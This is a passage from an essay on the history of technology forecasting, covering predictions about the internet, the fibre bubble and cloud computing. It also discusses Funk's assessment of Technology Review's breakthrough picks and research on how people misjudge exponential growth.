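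France is a partial exception. Its state telephone company gave subscribers free Minitel terminals from the early 1980s, and millions of households used them for directories, train tickets and chat. The company also let outside firms sell services through the network and collected their fees on the telephone bill. It seems a centrally controlled network could work if the operator paid for the terminals and left most of the services to others.

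American companies repeated the videotex mistake with interactive television. In 1995 Lewis Branscomb of Harvard, in a chapter that Elon University excerpts, described billions of dollars going into ventures for home shopping and video-on-demand. Others in the industry had begun to doubt these ventures. They told the National Academies in the mid-1990s that they could not make a business case for wiring homes without a "killer app", and that home entertainment might not earn enough. By then several million people were using the web over ordinary telephone lines.

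### Hopes and dismissals in the 1990s

According to Quartz, about 14 million people used the internet in 1993, most of them in universities and research institutions. Mosaic, the first widely used graphical web browser, appeared that year. Three dismissals of the internet from the following years are still famous.

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had become well known for tracking down a hacker, published "The Internet? Bah!" in *Newsweek* in February 1995. Stoll had been online for two decades and said he had enjoyed it, but he objected to predictions that networks would replace shops, newspapers and classrooms. He did not declare that the internet would fail, although later accounts, including Quartz's, say he did. He complained that nobody edited what appeared online, so a search for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar gave him hundreds of files and took fifteen minutes to sort out.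 He also wrote that the internet had no salespeople and no trustworthy way to send money, and that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

Stoll's comparison with the mall may well have been true when he made it, but he mistakenly treated it as evidence about the future. Near the bottom of an S-curve, even a technology that will reach most people looks negligible next to a shopping mall. Someone could also make money by removing the first two obstacles. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July, and search engines and encrypted card payments soon followed. When the article resurfaced in 2010, Stoll admitted he had been wrong and called it a "howler".

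Robert Metcalfe, an inventor of Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers within a building, raised nearly the opposite objection to Stoll's. In his *InfoWorld* column of December 1995, he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova" and collapse during 1996 because he thought it was growing too fast for its capacity. He also worried about security breaches and about telephone monopolies that had little reason to supply better lines. There were local failures, such as a 19-hour outage at America Online in August 1996, but the network as a whole kept working. Metcalfe had promised to eat his words, and at a web conference in April 1997 he blended the column with some liquid and swallowed it. He was wrong about the engineering, but he did see demand for the internet.

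The third dismissal is Krugman's prediction, published in the magazine *Red Herring* in June 1998, that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would look no greater than the fax machine's. He also argued against Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's value grows with the number of possible connections among its users. For *n* users that number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten users have 45 possible connections and a hundred have 4,950. Krugman replied that most of these connections are worthless because most people have nothing to say to each other, so the internet's growth would slow drastically.

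Krugman was right that Metcalfe's law is flawed. In 2006 Odlyzko, Bob Briscoe and Benjamin Tilly also argued that it overstates the value of large networks, and proposed that the value of a network with *n* users grows roughly as *n* log *n*. Quartz's figure for internet users in 2000 is 361 million, about 26 times its figure for 1993. Over those years, the network would have become about 665 times as valuable under Metcalfe's law and about 31 times as valuable under the *n* log *n* rule. Even under the second rule, the value to each user rises as others join, so the flaw gave no reason to expect growth to stop. Krugman said in 2013 that he had been trying to be provocative, though he confused the piece with an article he had written for the *New York Times Magazine*. He later agreed that he had been wrong.

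Bill Gates had reached the opposite view in May 1995. In a memo to Microsoft executives titled "The Internet Tidal Wave", which became public during the US government's antitrust case, he called the internet the most important development since the IBM PC. Microsoft had bet for twenty years on exponential improvement in computers, and Gates argued that communications networks would now improve even faster. He had also spent ten hours browsing the web and found almost nothing in Microsoft's file formats. He admitted in the memo that he had raised his estimate of the internet's importance in several stages.

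In *The Road Ahead*, published that November, Gates drew on hardware trends to describe a "wallet PC", a pocket device that would show messages, maps and photographs, much as a smartphone does. He also correctly predicted that viewers would choose films and programmes on demand. But he expected cable and telephone companies to lead this change, Quartz notes, even though he had told his staff that the internet was crucial to every part of the business. An internet company, Netflix, led it instead.

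The predictions of Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman are famous because they were wrong, so they are poor evidence of what most informed people thought. Elon University and the Pew Internet Project assembled a wider sample, a database of predictions from 1990 to 1995, and compared it with statements that they put to experts in 2004. The earlier commentators mostly agreed that people would form larger social networks online, copy digital products freely and face more surveillance by governments and businesses, and that attackers would target the network.

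Many of the hopeful predictions came with warnings. In 1993 the writer Howard Rheingold thought that virtual communities could support a grassroots electronic democracy if access did not become a privilege of the wealthy, but he also expected swindlers and cruelty. Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems, warned in 1995 that a criminal could attack one person with a gun but a million with a network. Another forecaster, in an example cited by Elon University, foresaw an open marketplace where anyone could sell a single poem or recipe. Some predictions went too far. In 1994 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, predicted that copyright would be dead within fifty years, but it has shown few signs of disappearing.

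The database underrepresents people who thought the internet unimportant, because they mostly didn't write about it. It shows that many people foresaw a great deal, but we can't use it to estimate what share of informed opinion they made up.

### Traffic, fibre and the crash

By the late 1990s investors were instead overestimating the internet. Their best-known figure came from managers at UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom and one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, who said that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in *The Emerging Digital Economy* in April 1998, and it soon appeared in business plans and analysts' reports.

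Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, who both worked at AT&T's laboratories, checked it against what carriers and public networks had disclosed. In 1998 they concluded that traffic was growing by about 100% a year, which means that it was doubling annually. The two rates may not sound very different, but compounding separates them quickly:

growth factor = 2^(days elapsed / doubling time in days)

Doubling every 100 days for four years (1,461 days) gives 2^14.61, or about 25,000-fold growth, while doubling every year gives 2^4, or 16-fold. A company that built for the faster rate when demand grew at the slower one would have more than 1,500 times the capacity it needed.

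The claim had once been nearly true. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic on the main American networks rose from about 16 terabytes (16 million megabytes) a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling roughly every 112 days as the public discovered the web. Growth then slowed. They estimated traffic at the end of 2000 at 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, 13 to 23 times the 1996 figure.

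A rough calculation would have exposed the problem. If traffic had grown 25,000-fold from its 1996 level, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month in 2000, or more than 3 gigabytes a day for each of the world's 361 million internet users. Most people at home still used dial-up modems, the fastest of which could carry about 0.6 gigabytes a day running nonstop.

The early growth of older technologies offered another way to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Roger W. Hough and Associates had collected such growth rates to test forecasts for Telidon, Canada's videotex system. Consultants thought that 600,000 Telidon sets were possible by 1986, up from 3,000 in 1980, which would have required growth of about 140% a year. Few technologies had kept up even 100% for more than about five years, so Hough's team called the forecast too optimistic, and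 Telidon never became a mass service. Television, the fastest case in their American data, grew by an average of 320% a year in its first five years. Doubling every 100 days is about 1,160% a year. The number of internet users grew by only about 59% a year between 1993 and 2000, close to the 50% that American telephones and cars averaged in their first ten years. Traffic and numbers of machines are different kinds of quantity, but the gap was wide enough that someone should have asked UUNET for its data.

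Telephone companies and new entrants borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, while engineers were learning to send dozens of colours of light down a single strand, each carrying its own signal. Capacity therefore grew much faster than the length of cable, and demand, which only doubled each year, could not keep up. Most of the new fibre lay unused, the price of long-distance capacity collapsed, and companies that had borrowed on the expectation of the old prices could not repay their debts. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

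The traffic claim is only part of the explanation. WorldCom had also falsified its accounts by billions of dollars. Shares in internet retailers, which owned no fibre, had begun to fall well before the big telephone bankruptcies. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78% of its value by October 2002. It didn't close above that peak until 2015. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% from their high.

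Internet use kept growing throughout the crash. The Census Bureau found internet access in 41.5% of American households in August 2000 and in just over 50% in September 2001. Nearly two billion people used the internet by 2010, according to Quartz, and the ITU's latest estimate of users is about seventeen times the figure for 2000. Investors who expected the internet to reach most of the world were right, but many had paid share prices that assumed this would happen within a few years.

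Krugman underestimated the scale of the internet. Stoll partly did too, though shops have lasted better than the people he was mocking expected, with online sales still only about a sixth of American retail. UUNET overestimated the internet's scale. The videotex and interactive television forecasts were wrong mainly about how people would use the technology, because the companies behind them expected to choose what people would see and do.

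Licklider, Taylor and Baran described the uses well but expected them much too soon. They forecast a network of critical size by 1974 and a home information industry from about 1980. Neither arrived on anything like the expected scale until the 1990s. Their errors on Mullins's measure are positive by a decade or more, which is the sign expected under the two-part claim for moon bases and flying cars.

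## Forecasts of cloud computing, from the computer utility to Amazon

Forecasters in the 1960s described cloud computing well but expected it decades too early. A cloud provider keeps many thousands of computers in large data centres and charges customers for what they use. Its software divides each computer into several *virtual machines*, which behave like separate computers and which customers can rent by the hour. Some providers also rent out finished programs, such as those for email or sales records, an arrangement called software as a service.

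Much of the saving comes from pooling demand. Suppose that each of 100 companies needs ten servers on an average day, with a standard deviation of five. Each company might own 20 servers, the average plus two standard deviations, to cope with nearly all its busy days, so the 100 companies would own 2,000. If their demand varies independently, the standard deviation of their combined demand is only 5 × √100 = 50. A shared data centre could then give about the same protection with 1,000 + 2 × 50 = 1,100 servers. The saving shrinks if the companies are all busy at once, as shops are before Christmas.

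### The computer utility

At MIT's centennial celebration in 1961, John McCarthy suggested, without giving a date, that computing might someday become a public utility like the telephone system (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative*, 2011). Subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used, and some might sell services to others.

Engineers were then building the first *time-sharing* systems, in which a large computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) expected such systems to grow into an "information utility" that would reach homes, offices and factories. Shops would check a customer's credit instantly, families would order from catalogues at a terminal, and a stock exchange could run without floor traders.

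Greenberger also explained how computing differs from electricity. Electricity is uniform, and customers don't direct it the way they direct a computation as it runs. Sharing a computer also adds overhead, because the machine has to supervise many programs and move them in and out of memory. In experiments at the time, this could raise the real cost to several times what a simple calculation implied, though Greenberger expected better machines to reduce the overhead. He suggested that by 2000 a shared computing service might be as common as the telephone was in 1964. About four in five American households had a telephone in 1964, roughly twice the share that had internet access in 2000.

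The Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill wrote a book on the subject, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966). *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* describes how he explored features that became common in the twenty-first century, including charging by use and a supply that seems unlimited to customers.

Others were more definite about timing. In 1966 Manley Irwin of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telephone regulator, wrote that data centres would probably sell computing power to the public within a decade, much as utilities sold electricity (quoted in History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*). In 1967 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that in twenty years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant (reprinted in infostory's *Peter Drucker on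 Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)*, 2016).

Companies and journalists were just as confident. General Electric projected that 75% of all computers would support time-sharing by 1970. *Business Week* expected the time-sharing market to grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion in five years. That would have required growth of about 160% a year, faster than in the Telidon forecast that Hough's team later called too optimistic. General Electric planned to challenge IBM partly by dominating time-sharing, but in 1970 it agreed to sell its computer operations other than time-sharing to Honeywell.

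### Why companies bought their own computers

Time-sharing did become a real business. By 1975 one of its leading firms, Tymshare, handled about 450,000 sessions a month, according to the Computer History Museum, and by the late 1970s its network was larger than the ARPANET. But the industry collapsed twice, as the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly recounts in *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service*, published in Communications of the ACM. In the recession of 1970, customers cut spending on computer services as readily as they cut business travel. Shares in University Computing, which had centres in 30 states and a dozen countries, fell from a peak of $186 to $17.

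Telephone charges were a more lasting problem. According to *History of Computer Communications*, the cost of the line made time-sharing unprofitable once a terminal was more than about a hundred miles from the computer. Meanwhile, computers were becoming small and cheap enough for a single laboratory or department to own. Ninety-one new companies introduced these *minicomputers* between 1968 and 1972.

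The second collapse came in 1983 and 1984, when personal computers made renting uneconomic for most regular users. Time-sharing cost $10 to $20 an hour, and a regular user might spend $300 a month. The choice between owning and renting depends on how many hours someone uses the machine:

break-even hours per month = monthly cost of owning / hourly price of renting

Suppose a personal computer cost $3,000 and lasted three years, or about $83 a month. Renting computer time at $15 an hour would be cheaper only for someone who needed fewer than six hours a month, and the regular user was buying about twenty hours. A personal computer also responded at once and needed no telephone line.

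Supporters of the computer utility expected large machines to keep their cost advantage over small ones. One of them, Lee Selwyn, wrote in 1966 that economies of scale were becoming more pronounced. Cheap microprocessors later removed much of that advantage, while communication stayed expensive, as Licklider and Taylor had feared. By 2009, Campbell-Kelly observed, both conditions had reversed. Communication cost almost nothing by 1980s standards, and companies were spending heavily on security and upgrades for their own increasingly complicated systems.

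Drucker's forecast fails even under Mullins's 30% rule, which would have allowed six years either side of 1987. If Amazon's launch of rented computers in 2006 counts as the arrival of the computer utility, Irwin's forecast was 30 years too early and Drucker's was 19. Drucker's error would be larger by his own standard, because many large companies still run some of their own computers. *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again* questions whether a true computer utility has ever existed.

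These errors are in the same direction as the errors about Moon bases. Cloud computing can look like an overlooked technology partly because it got its name so late. A search for the term in forecasts from the 1960s would find nothing, even in a book about the idea. Engineers had long drawn a network as a vague, cloud-like bubble when its contents didn't matter. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why do we call it ‘the cloud’?* (2015), the first official use of "cloud computing" was probably in a 1996 document by the computer maker Compaq, and the term caught on only after Amazon's launch.

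### Amazon's cloud business

Companies tried to sell software over the internet in the late 1990s. According to eWeek, many of these *application service providers* failed after a rapid boom, but Salesforce, which rented out software for managing customers, survived. The technology writer Nicholas Carr revived the larger forecast of a computer utility in 2005. In his introduction to a 2015 reprint of his article, *The End of Corporate Computing*, on Rough Type, he recalls that many big technology companies and their customers had considered the idea laughable.

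Carr argued that companies were wasting most of their computing capacity. He cited a study of 1,000 servers in six corporate data centres, which found that most of the servers used only 10% to 35% of their capacity. He compared these data centres to the private power plants of early factories. In 1902 the US had 50,000 such plants and only 3,600 utility stations. Utilities produced 40% of the country's electricity in 1907 and 80% by 1930.

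He expected the change to take years and thought that managers' attitudes would delay it more than technology would. The companies he thought might run the new utilities included IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun, specialised hosting firms, Google "and even Amazon.com". In 1964, Greenberger had similarly included "the big computer users" among the companies that might run an information utility.

Amazon began renting storage in March 2006, at 15 cents per gigabyte a month, and virtual machines that August, at 10 cents an hour. Investors were already worried about its spending. In July its shares had fallen by about a fifth in a day after it reported that quarterly profit had more than halved. In November *BusinessWeek* put Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, on its cover with the headline "Jeff Bezos' Risky Bet", and wrote that Wall Street wanted him "to mind the store". Investors' doubts were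 understandable, since Amazon had thin profit margins and did not report cloud revenue separately.

The best-known dismissal came from Larry Ellison, who ran the database company Oracle. In September 2008 he told analysts that the industry had redefined cloud computing to include everything it already did, and called the talk about it "complete gibberish". But he was attacking the label more than the business. He had invested his own money in Salesforce and NetSuite, which rented out software online, and he said Oracle would make cloud announcements too. He still underestimated how much would change, since he said he couldn't see what Oracle would do differently. Oracle later built data centres to rent out, and its shares rose 36% in one day in September 2025 after it forecast rapid growth in that business.

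The consultancy McKinsey made a more careful case in its April 2009 report, *Clearing the Air on Cloud Computing*. It estimated that a large company would pay Amazon $366 a month for computing capacity that cost $150 in the company's own data centre. McKinsey accepted that small and medium-sized companies could save money by renting, but advised large ones to make better use of the servers they had.

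The result depends heavily on how steadily a company uses its machines. If both prices are for a server that runs all month, owning costs $150 whether or not anyone uses it. Renting is cheaper if the company needs the server for less than 150/366, or 41%, of the time. Most of the servers in Carr's example were below that level of use, but their owners wouldn't necessarily have saved money by renting, because a server that runs at 20% of capacity all day is never idle. The company can't hand it back for part of the day without first moving its work elsewhere.

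McKinsey may therefore have been right about many large companies in 2009, but its analysis was a poor guide to the next decade because Amazon kept cutting prices. It announced its 42nd price cut in March 2014. New companies, which had no data centre to compare with Amazon's, could also start without buying servers.

Labour costs made such comparisons even harder. In *The Cloud Imperative*, Simson Garfinkel estimated that a department of 50 people could buy an email server and its software for about $3,250, or rent Microsoft's service for $6,000 a year. He still recommended renting, because the $3,250 didn't include the wages of whoever kept the server running and secure. But in a March 2011 survey he cites, most managers said they would prefer a private cloud, run by their own company.

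Campbell-Kelly was cautious for a different reason, the history of time-sharing, which was the closest precedent for the cloud. He warned in 2009 that a recession could hurt cloud providers as one had hurt time-sharing firms, and that cheaper, simpler equipment could bring computing back in-house. Both warnings were reasonable, but he did not predict either outcome, and neither stopped the cloud's growth over the next decade.

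Amazon first reported its cloud results separately in April 2015. Sales for the quarter were $1.57 billion and operating profit was $265 million, which surprised analysts who had assumed the business was losing money or barely breaking even. Amazon's shares rose by about 14% the next day. In the following quarter, as Rough Type notes, cloud sales nearly doubled from a year earlier and the profit margin reached 21%. Amazon would have made a loss without the cloud profits.

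### Market forecasts and outcomes

Banks and research firms had been forecasting the size of the cloud market since about 2008. Their figures are hard to compare because the forecasters counted different things, which supports Ellison's complaint about the label. The investment bank Merrill Lynch and the research firm Gartner included online advertising because it paid for services such as web search. Another research firm, IDC, counted only computing services sold to customers. The bank UBS forecast only Amazon's cloud revenue. The research firm Forrester made separate forecasts for all public cloud services, meaning those open to any customer, and for rented infrastructure such as virtual machines and storage.

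| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, 2008: market in 2011, with advertising | $160 billion | About $91 billion |
| IDC, 2008: market in 2012 | $42 billion | About $40 billion |
| Gartner, 2009: market in 2013, with advertising | $150 billion | About $131 billion |
| UBS, 2010: Amazon's cloud revenue in 2014 | $2.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Forrester, 2011: public cloud services in 2020 | $159 billion | About $270 billion |
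| Forrester, 2011: rented public infrastructure | Peak of $5.9 billion in 2014, then decline | $64 billion in 2020 |

Of the three market forecasts that looked three or four years ahead, two were too high and one was about right. The nine-year forecasts were too low. This fits Amara's law, but UBS's forecast was too low after only four years, and six widely reported forecasts are too few to establish a pattern.

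Forrester's infrastructure forecast was the worst of them. Several years after cloud computing had begun to spread, the firm's analysts expected competition to turn computing into a commodity and push prices down until revenue shrank. Prices did fall, but customers bought so much more that revenue kept rising. Amazon's cloud business alone took in $7.9 billion in 2015, more than Forrester had expected the whole infrastructure market to reach at its peak.

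In November 2024 Gartner estimated that customers would spend $596 billion on public cloud services that year, and forecast $723 billion for 2025. Gartner no longer includes advertising in these totals. Amazon's cloud revenue reached $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025, more than four times its cloud revenue for all of 2015.

### Funk's study of "breakthrough technologies"

*Technology Review*, a magazine that MIT owns, has published a list of ten emerging technologies every year since 2001 except 2002. The magazine said the technologies on its first list would soon have "a profound impact on the economy" and change people's lives and jobs. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) checked the 40 picks from 2001 and 2003 to 2005, using revenue figures mostly from 2015.

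Funk searched for each technology's name with terms such as "market size", and took past sales from summaries of market reports. If a name produced little, he tried related ones, such as "big data" for data mining and "smart grid" for power grid control. Where a definition was uncertain, he either accepted the larger figure or left the technology out. He excluded seven picks because their names were too broad for anyone to have measured a market.

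| Annual sales | Number of picks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 | Data mining |
| $50–100 billion | 0 | |
| $10–50 billion | 3 | Power grid control, biometrics, distributed storage |
| $5–10 billion | 2 | Microphotonics, RNA interference |
| $1–5 billion | 6 | Grid computing, natural language processing |
| $100 million–1 billion | 7 | Personal genomics, brain-machine interfaces |
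| Under $100 million | 14 | Nanowires, T-rays, mobile-phone viruses |
| Not measured | 7 | Universal translation, Bayesian machine learning |

Four of the 40 picks had therefore passed $10 billion. Funk then looked through the business press for technologies that had passed the same mark by 2015 but had not begun to grow when the lists appeared. He found eight that the magazine, by his account, had never picked:

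- smartphones ($400 billion)
- cloud computing ($175 billion)
- the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with network connections ($130 billion)
- tablet computers ($60 billion)
- social networking ($23.6 billion)
- financial technology such as lending between individuals ($20 billion)
- electronic books ($14.5 billion in the US alone)
- wearable computers ($13.8 billion)

Funk blames the poor record mainly on the experts the editors consulted. University researchers earn recognition by publishing new science, so they tend to see innovation as a line from scientific discovery to invention to product. They also think most readily of the work their colleagues discuss. Many of the picks, such as glycomics and metabolomics, sound like research fields, whereas the eight missed technologies are products and services.

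Funk recommends a method he associates with Silicon Valley. The forecaster tracks fast-improving components, such as processors, memory and internet connections, and asks what new products they will make affordable. For instance, cheap flash memory made phones with many apps practical, and faster connections did the same for cloud computing. Funk points out that all four successful picks benefited from such improvements. Albright had found something similar in the forecasts of Kahn and Wiener.

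The history of the computer utility shows a limit to this method. Greenberger and other forecasters of the 1960s also reasoned from the falling cost of computing. They correctly expected computing to reach far more people, but wrongly expected those people to share large central machines. To predict where the computers would be, they also needed to know how quickly small machines would improve compared with large ones, and how quickly communication would get cheaper. Funk did not test whether forecasters who use his method do better, but proposed that as a question for further research.

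### How strong is Funk's evidence?

Funk's comparison treats picks and omissions differently. The editors chose their 40 technologies in advance, but Funk chose the eight successes after seeing the outcome. He did not count the many technologies that the magazine ignored and that went nowhere. It is also unclear how many hits a good list would contain. If each pick had a one-in-ten chance, the expected number of successes out of 40 would be four. The magazine gave no probabilities, though its phrase "will soon have a profound impact" suggests much more confidence than that.

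He also compares the magazine unfavourably with Kahn and Wiener, whose success rate was over 40%. But Albright's judges asked only whether a predicted innovation had occurred, while Funk required more than $10 billion in sales. "Multiple uses for lasers" would pass Albright's test whatever the size of the market.

Counting cloud computing among the magazine's omissions is questionable. The 2003 list included grid computing, which links many machines to work as one, and two years later Carr named it as one of three advances that would make utility computing possible. Techdirt's *10 Emerging Technologies That Will Change the World*, a reaction to the list at the time, called grid computing an "obvious" prediction. The 2004 list included distributed storage, which Funk equates with cloud storage. He therefore counts cloud storage as one of the magazine's four large successes and the rest of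 cloud computing as one of its large failures.

Funk's figure of $175 billion for the cloud is also generous. It comes from Gartner, whose total for 2015 included about $79 billion of online advertising. Without advertising, the market was about $96 billion, including about $16 billion for rented infrastructure. Cloud computing still passes his threshold on either measure, but by much less on the second.

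MIT Technology Review's *Other People's Breakthrough Technologies* (2013) compared the magazine's annual list of breakthroughs with a list from McKinsey, which by then ranked the cloud among the twelve technologies likely to be most disruptive over the next decade. The magazine's editors had left out the cloud partly because they preferred specific technologies to broad trends such as the cloud and the mobile internet. The omission is therefore weaker evidence that they thought the cloud unimportant. It also shows how an annual list can exclude technologies that spread gradually, because they may have no single advance for the editors to pick in a given year.

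The magazine did pick some of the missed technologies in some form. Brookings' *Ten innovations that could change the world* mentions smart watches among the magazine's earlier choices, and Brookings mentioned cloud streaming a year later. The magazine picked Facebook's Timeline feature in 2012. These choices came too late to count as early forecasts, but they make it harder to separate the technologies the magazine missed from those it noticed in another form.

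Sales also don't measure some kinds of importance. Funk found no market for universal translation and put natural language processing, the use of computers to handle human language, at only $1–5 billion. But Google was already offering translation to hundreds of millions of people for free, which adds little to sales figures. Natural language processing has since produced the large language models behind chatbots. OpenAI, which sells them, took in more than $10 billion in 2025, so this pick would now pass Funk's threshold. But this took more than twenty years, and the magazine had said "soon". Funk argues that a forecast that takes longer than 10 to 15 years to come true is of little use to anyone deciding what to fund.

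Even if Funk's count is correct, it only partly supports the claim about subtle and dramatic technologies. Nanowires and glycomics did badly, but neither would have arrived as a visible event. Smartphones and tablets did well, but Funk dates them from the launches of the iPhone in 2007 and the iPad in 2010, which were highly visible. His results better fit his own distinction between technologies that begin in science and those built from improving components.

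In January 2026, *Technology Review* published an opinion piece about the magazine's failed picks by Fábio Duarte, who teaches at MIT. According to MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops*, a notice from MIT's urban planning department, the piece grew out of a course he taught with James Scott and discusses why some picks failed and how to reverse those failures. Duarte and Zhang (2025) give more of the reasoning in their essay *techno-optimism and the flop*. The disappointments they list include phones with 3D displays (picked in 2010), materials that would instantly heal wounds (2007) and cars that communicate with one another (2015). They don't score every pick, so their examples can't give a failure rate.

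Duarte and Zhang want the magazine to keep making bold choices, but also to examine its failures and state what each technology is supposed to achieve. In 2015 the magazine picked Project Loon, Google's plan to provide internet access from balloons, which closed in 2021. SpaceX's Starlink satellites have since brought the internet to many of the remote places Loon was meant to reach, so the editors were right about the goal but chose the wrong technology. Grid computing also looks like a better pick when judged by its goal. It never became a large market under its own name, but three years after the magazine picked it, Amazon was renting out pooled computers by the hour.

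## Why steady growth is underestimated and spectacular projects are overestimated

Funk blames poor forecasts on the choice of experts, since university researchers think of discoveries before products. Economists and psychologists have proposed several other causes, but most explain why people misjudge new technologies of any kind. A cause helps explain why forecasters underestimate subtle technologies and overestimate dramatic ones only if it lowers forecasts of the former or raises forecasts of the latter. The explanation must also be consistent with the forecasts of Licklider, Baran and Drucker, who expected networks and shared computers to arrive much sooner than they did.

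### Misjudged curves

Suppose that 1% of households own a new device, and that the odds of owning it (owners divided by non-owners) double every year. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after *n* years they are 2^n to 99:

share of households after n years = 2^n / (2^n + 99)

This is an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. Two forecasters see only the figures for the start and year 2. The first draws a straight line through them, and the second assumes that ownership will keep multiplying by about 3.9 every two years.

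| Year | Actual share | Straight line | Constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 24% | 8% | 30% |
| 7 | 56% | 11% | 115% |
| 10 | 91% | 15% | about 880% |

By year 10 the first forecaster is too low by a factor of six, and the second expects almost nine times as many owners as there are households. The second forecaster could notice the error, because ownership can't exceed 100% of households. Internet traffic has no such obvious ceiling, which may be why the claim that it doubled every 100 days lasted so long. A straight line can also give a forecast that is too high. Ownership rises from 39% to 56% between years 6 and 7, and a line through those two points reaches 108% in year 10. Whether a forecast is too high or too low depends on the rule the forecaster uses and where along the curve they apply it.

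Experiments suggest that most people tend to make the first forecaster's mistake. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) define *exponential growth bias* as the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them by intuition. In the best-known early experiments, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue series of growing numbers. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a later paper, gives the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, growing by a factor of about 2.7 each year. Five years later it would reach 22,026.

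Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise the 1975 result in a formula. If the true growth factor is e^b, people behave as if it were αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. People in these experiments did compound growth, but at far too low a rate. In the example, *b* is 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the perceived growth factor is e^0.2, or about 1.22, and the answer is about 400 instead of 22,026.

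Wagenaar and Timmers also tested whether more data would help. They gave 128 psychology students in Leiden twenty seconds for each problem. Some students saw the climb from 3 to 148 as three numbers, others as five or seven. The correct continuation was about 8,100, but the equations they fitted to the answers imply a typical answer of about 780 from students who saw three numbers and 320 from those who saw seven. With more numbers, the steps between them look smaller, and people seem to judge growth by the steps. Students who saw only three numbers were willing to give bigger answers, but they were no more sensitive to the growth rate.

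Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and urges researchers to evaluate such work before citing it. But later experiments found the bias independently. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and still classed about a third of them as ignoring compounding altogether. Stango and Zinman found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less than less biased households with similar characteristics.

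The wording of a growth rate strongly affects people's estimates. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment about a spreading disease in which people who heard that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, when the true figure was about a million. Others heard the same rate described as cases doubling every three days, and their median answer was 256,000. When the doubling time was eight days, the median answer was slightly too high.

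Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, unintentionally found a pattern close to Amara's law. In March 2020 they asked Americans how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of five recent days. People treated exponential growth as nearly linear, so their average guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. But they were estimating past cases, while someone forecasting a technology doesn't know where the curve will end up.

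These experiments differ from technology forecasting in a more serious way. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that growth would continue uninhibited, but real growth doesn't continue that way. In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) note that many exponential trends are the early part of a logistic one, so it can be sensible to expect growth to slow down. Hough's team correctly expected such a slowdown when it doubted the forecast for Telidon.

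In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other people to predict the impact of COVID-19 by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were more accurate and better calibrated, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic. Some of that error may have come from wrong assumptions about policy and behaviour rather than from misjudging compounding.

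Solar power is a closer parallel to the internet. The strategy+business article *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?* describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra comparing the International Energy Agency's forecasts with what followed. For 15 years running, the agency forecast something like a steady line while solar installations curved upwards. Its analysts presumably understand compound interest, but the article attributes part of their error to feedback. Larger production made panels cheaper, and growth attracted research money, lenders and favourable policies, all of which raised production further.

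Growth bias should lower long-range forecasts of subtle technologies, because their adoption compounds, but it shouldn't affect forecasts of a first Moon base, which is a single event with no adoption curve to misjudge. The bias doesn't explain the early dates that Licklider and Drucker gave. UUNET's managers and *Business Week* overestimated growth instead, because they assumed that a short burst would continue for years.

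### Unknown uses and missing complements

A forecaster can predict a technology's growth curve correctly and still misjudge what it will be used for. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why people so often fail to foresee the effects of inventions that already work. Lawyers in Bell Labs' patent department at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser, because light waves had never mattered to communications. By 1988 a transatlantic cable using lasers and optical fibre could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966.

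Rosenberg traces such failures to several kinds of uncertainty:

- New technologies start out primitive. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long, so it was reasonable to think the world needed only a few machines like it.
- An invention may depend on another that doesn't exist yet. The optical fibre of the early 1960s was too crude for telephone calls.
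- People picture a new system as an addition to the old one. In the 1830s they thought of railways as feeders for canals.
- Inventors often set out to solve a narrow problem. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines.
- Somebody has to identify a need that people will pay to satisfy. Marconi expected radio to serve ships, navies and newspapers, while David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant who later led the company RCA, wanted to send music and news into every home.

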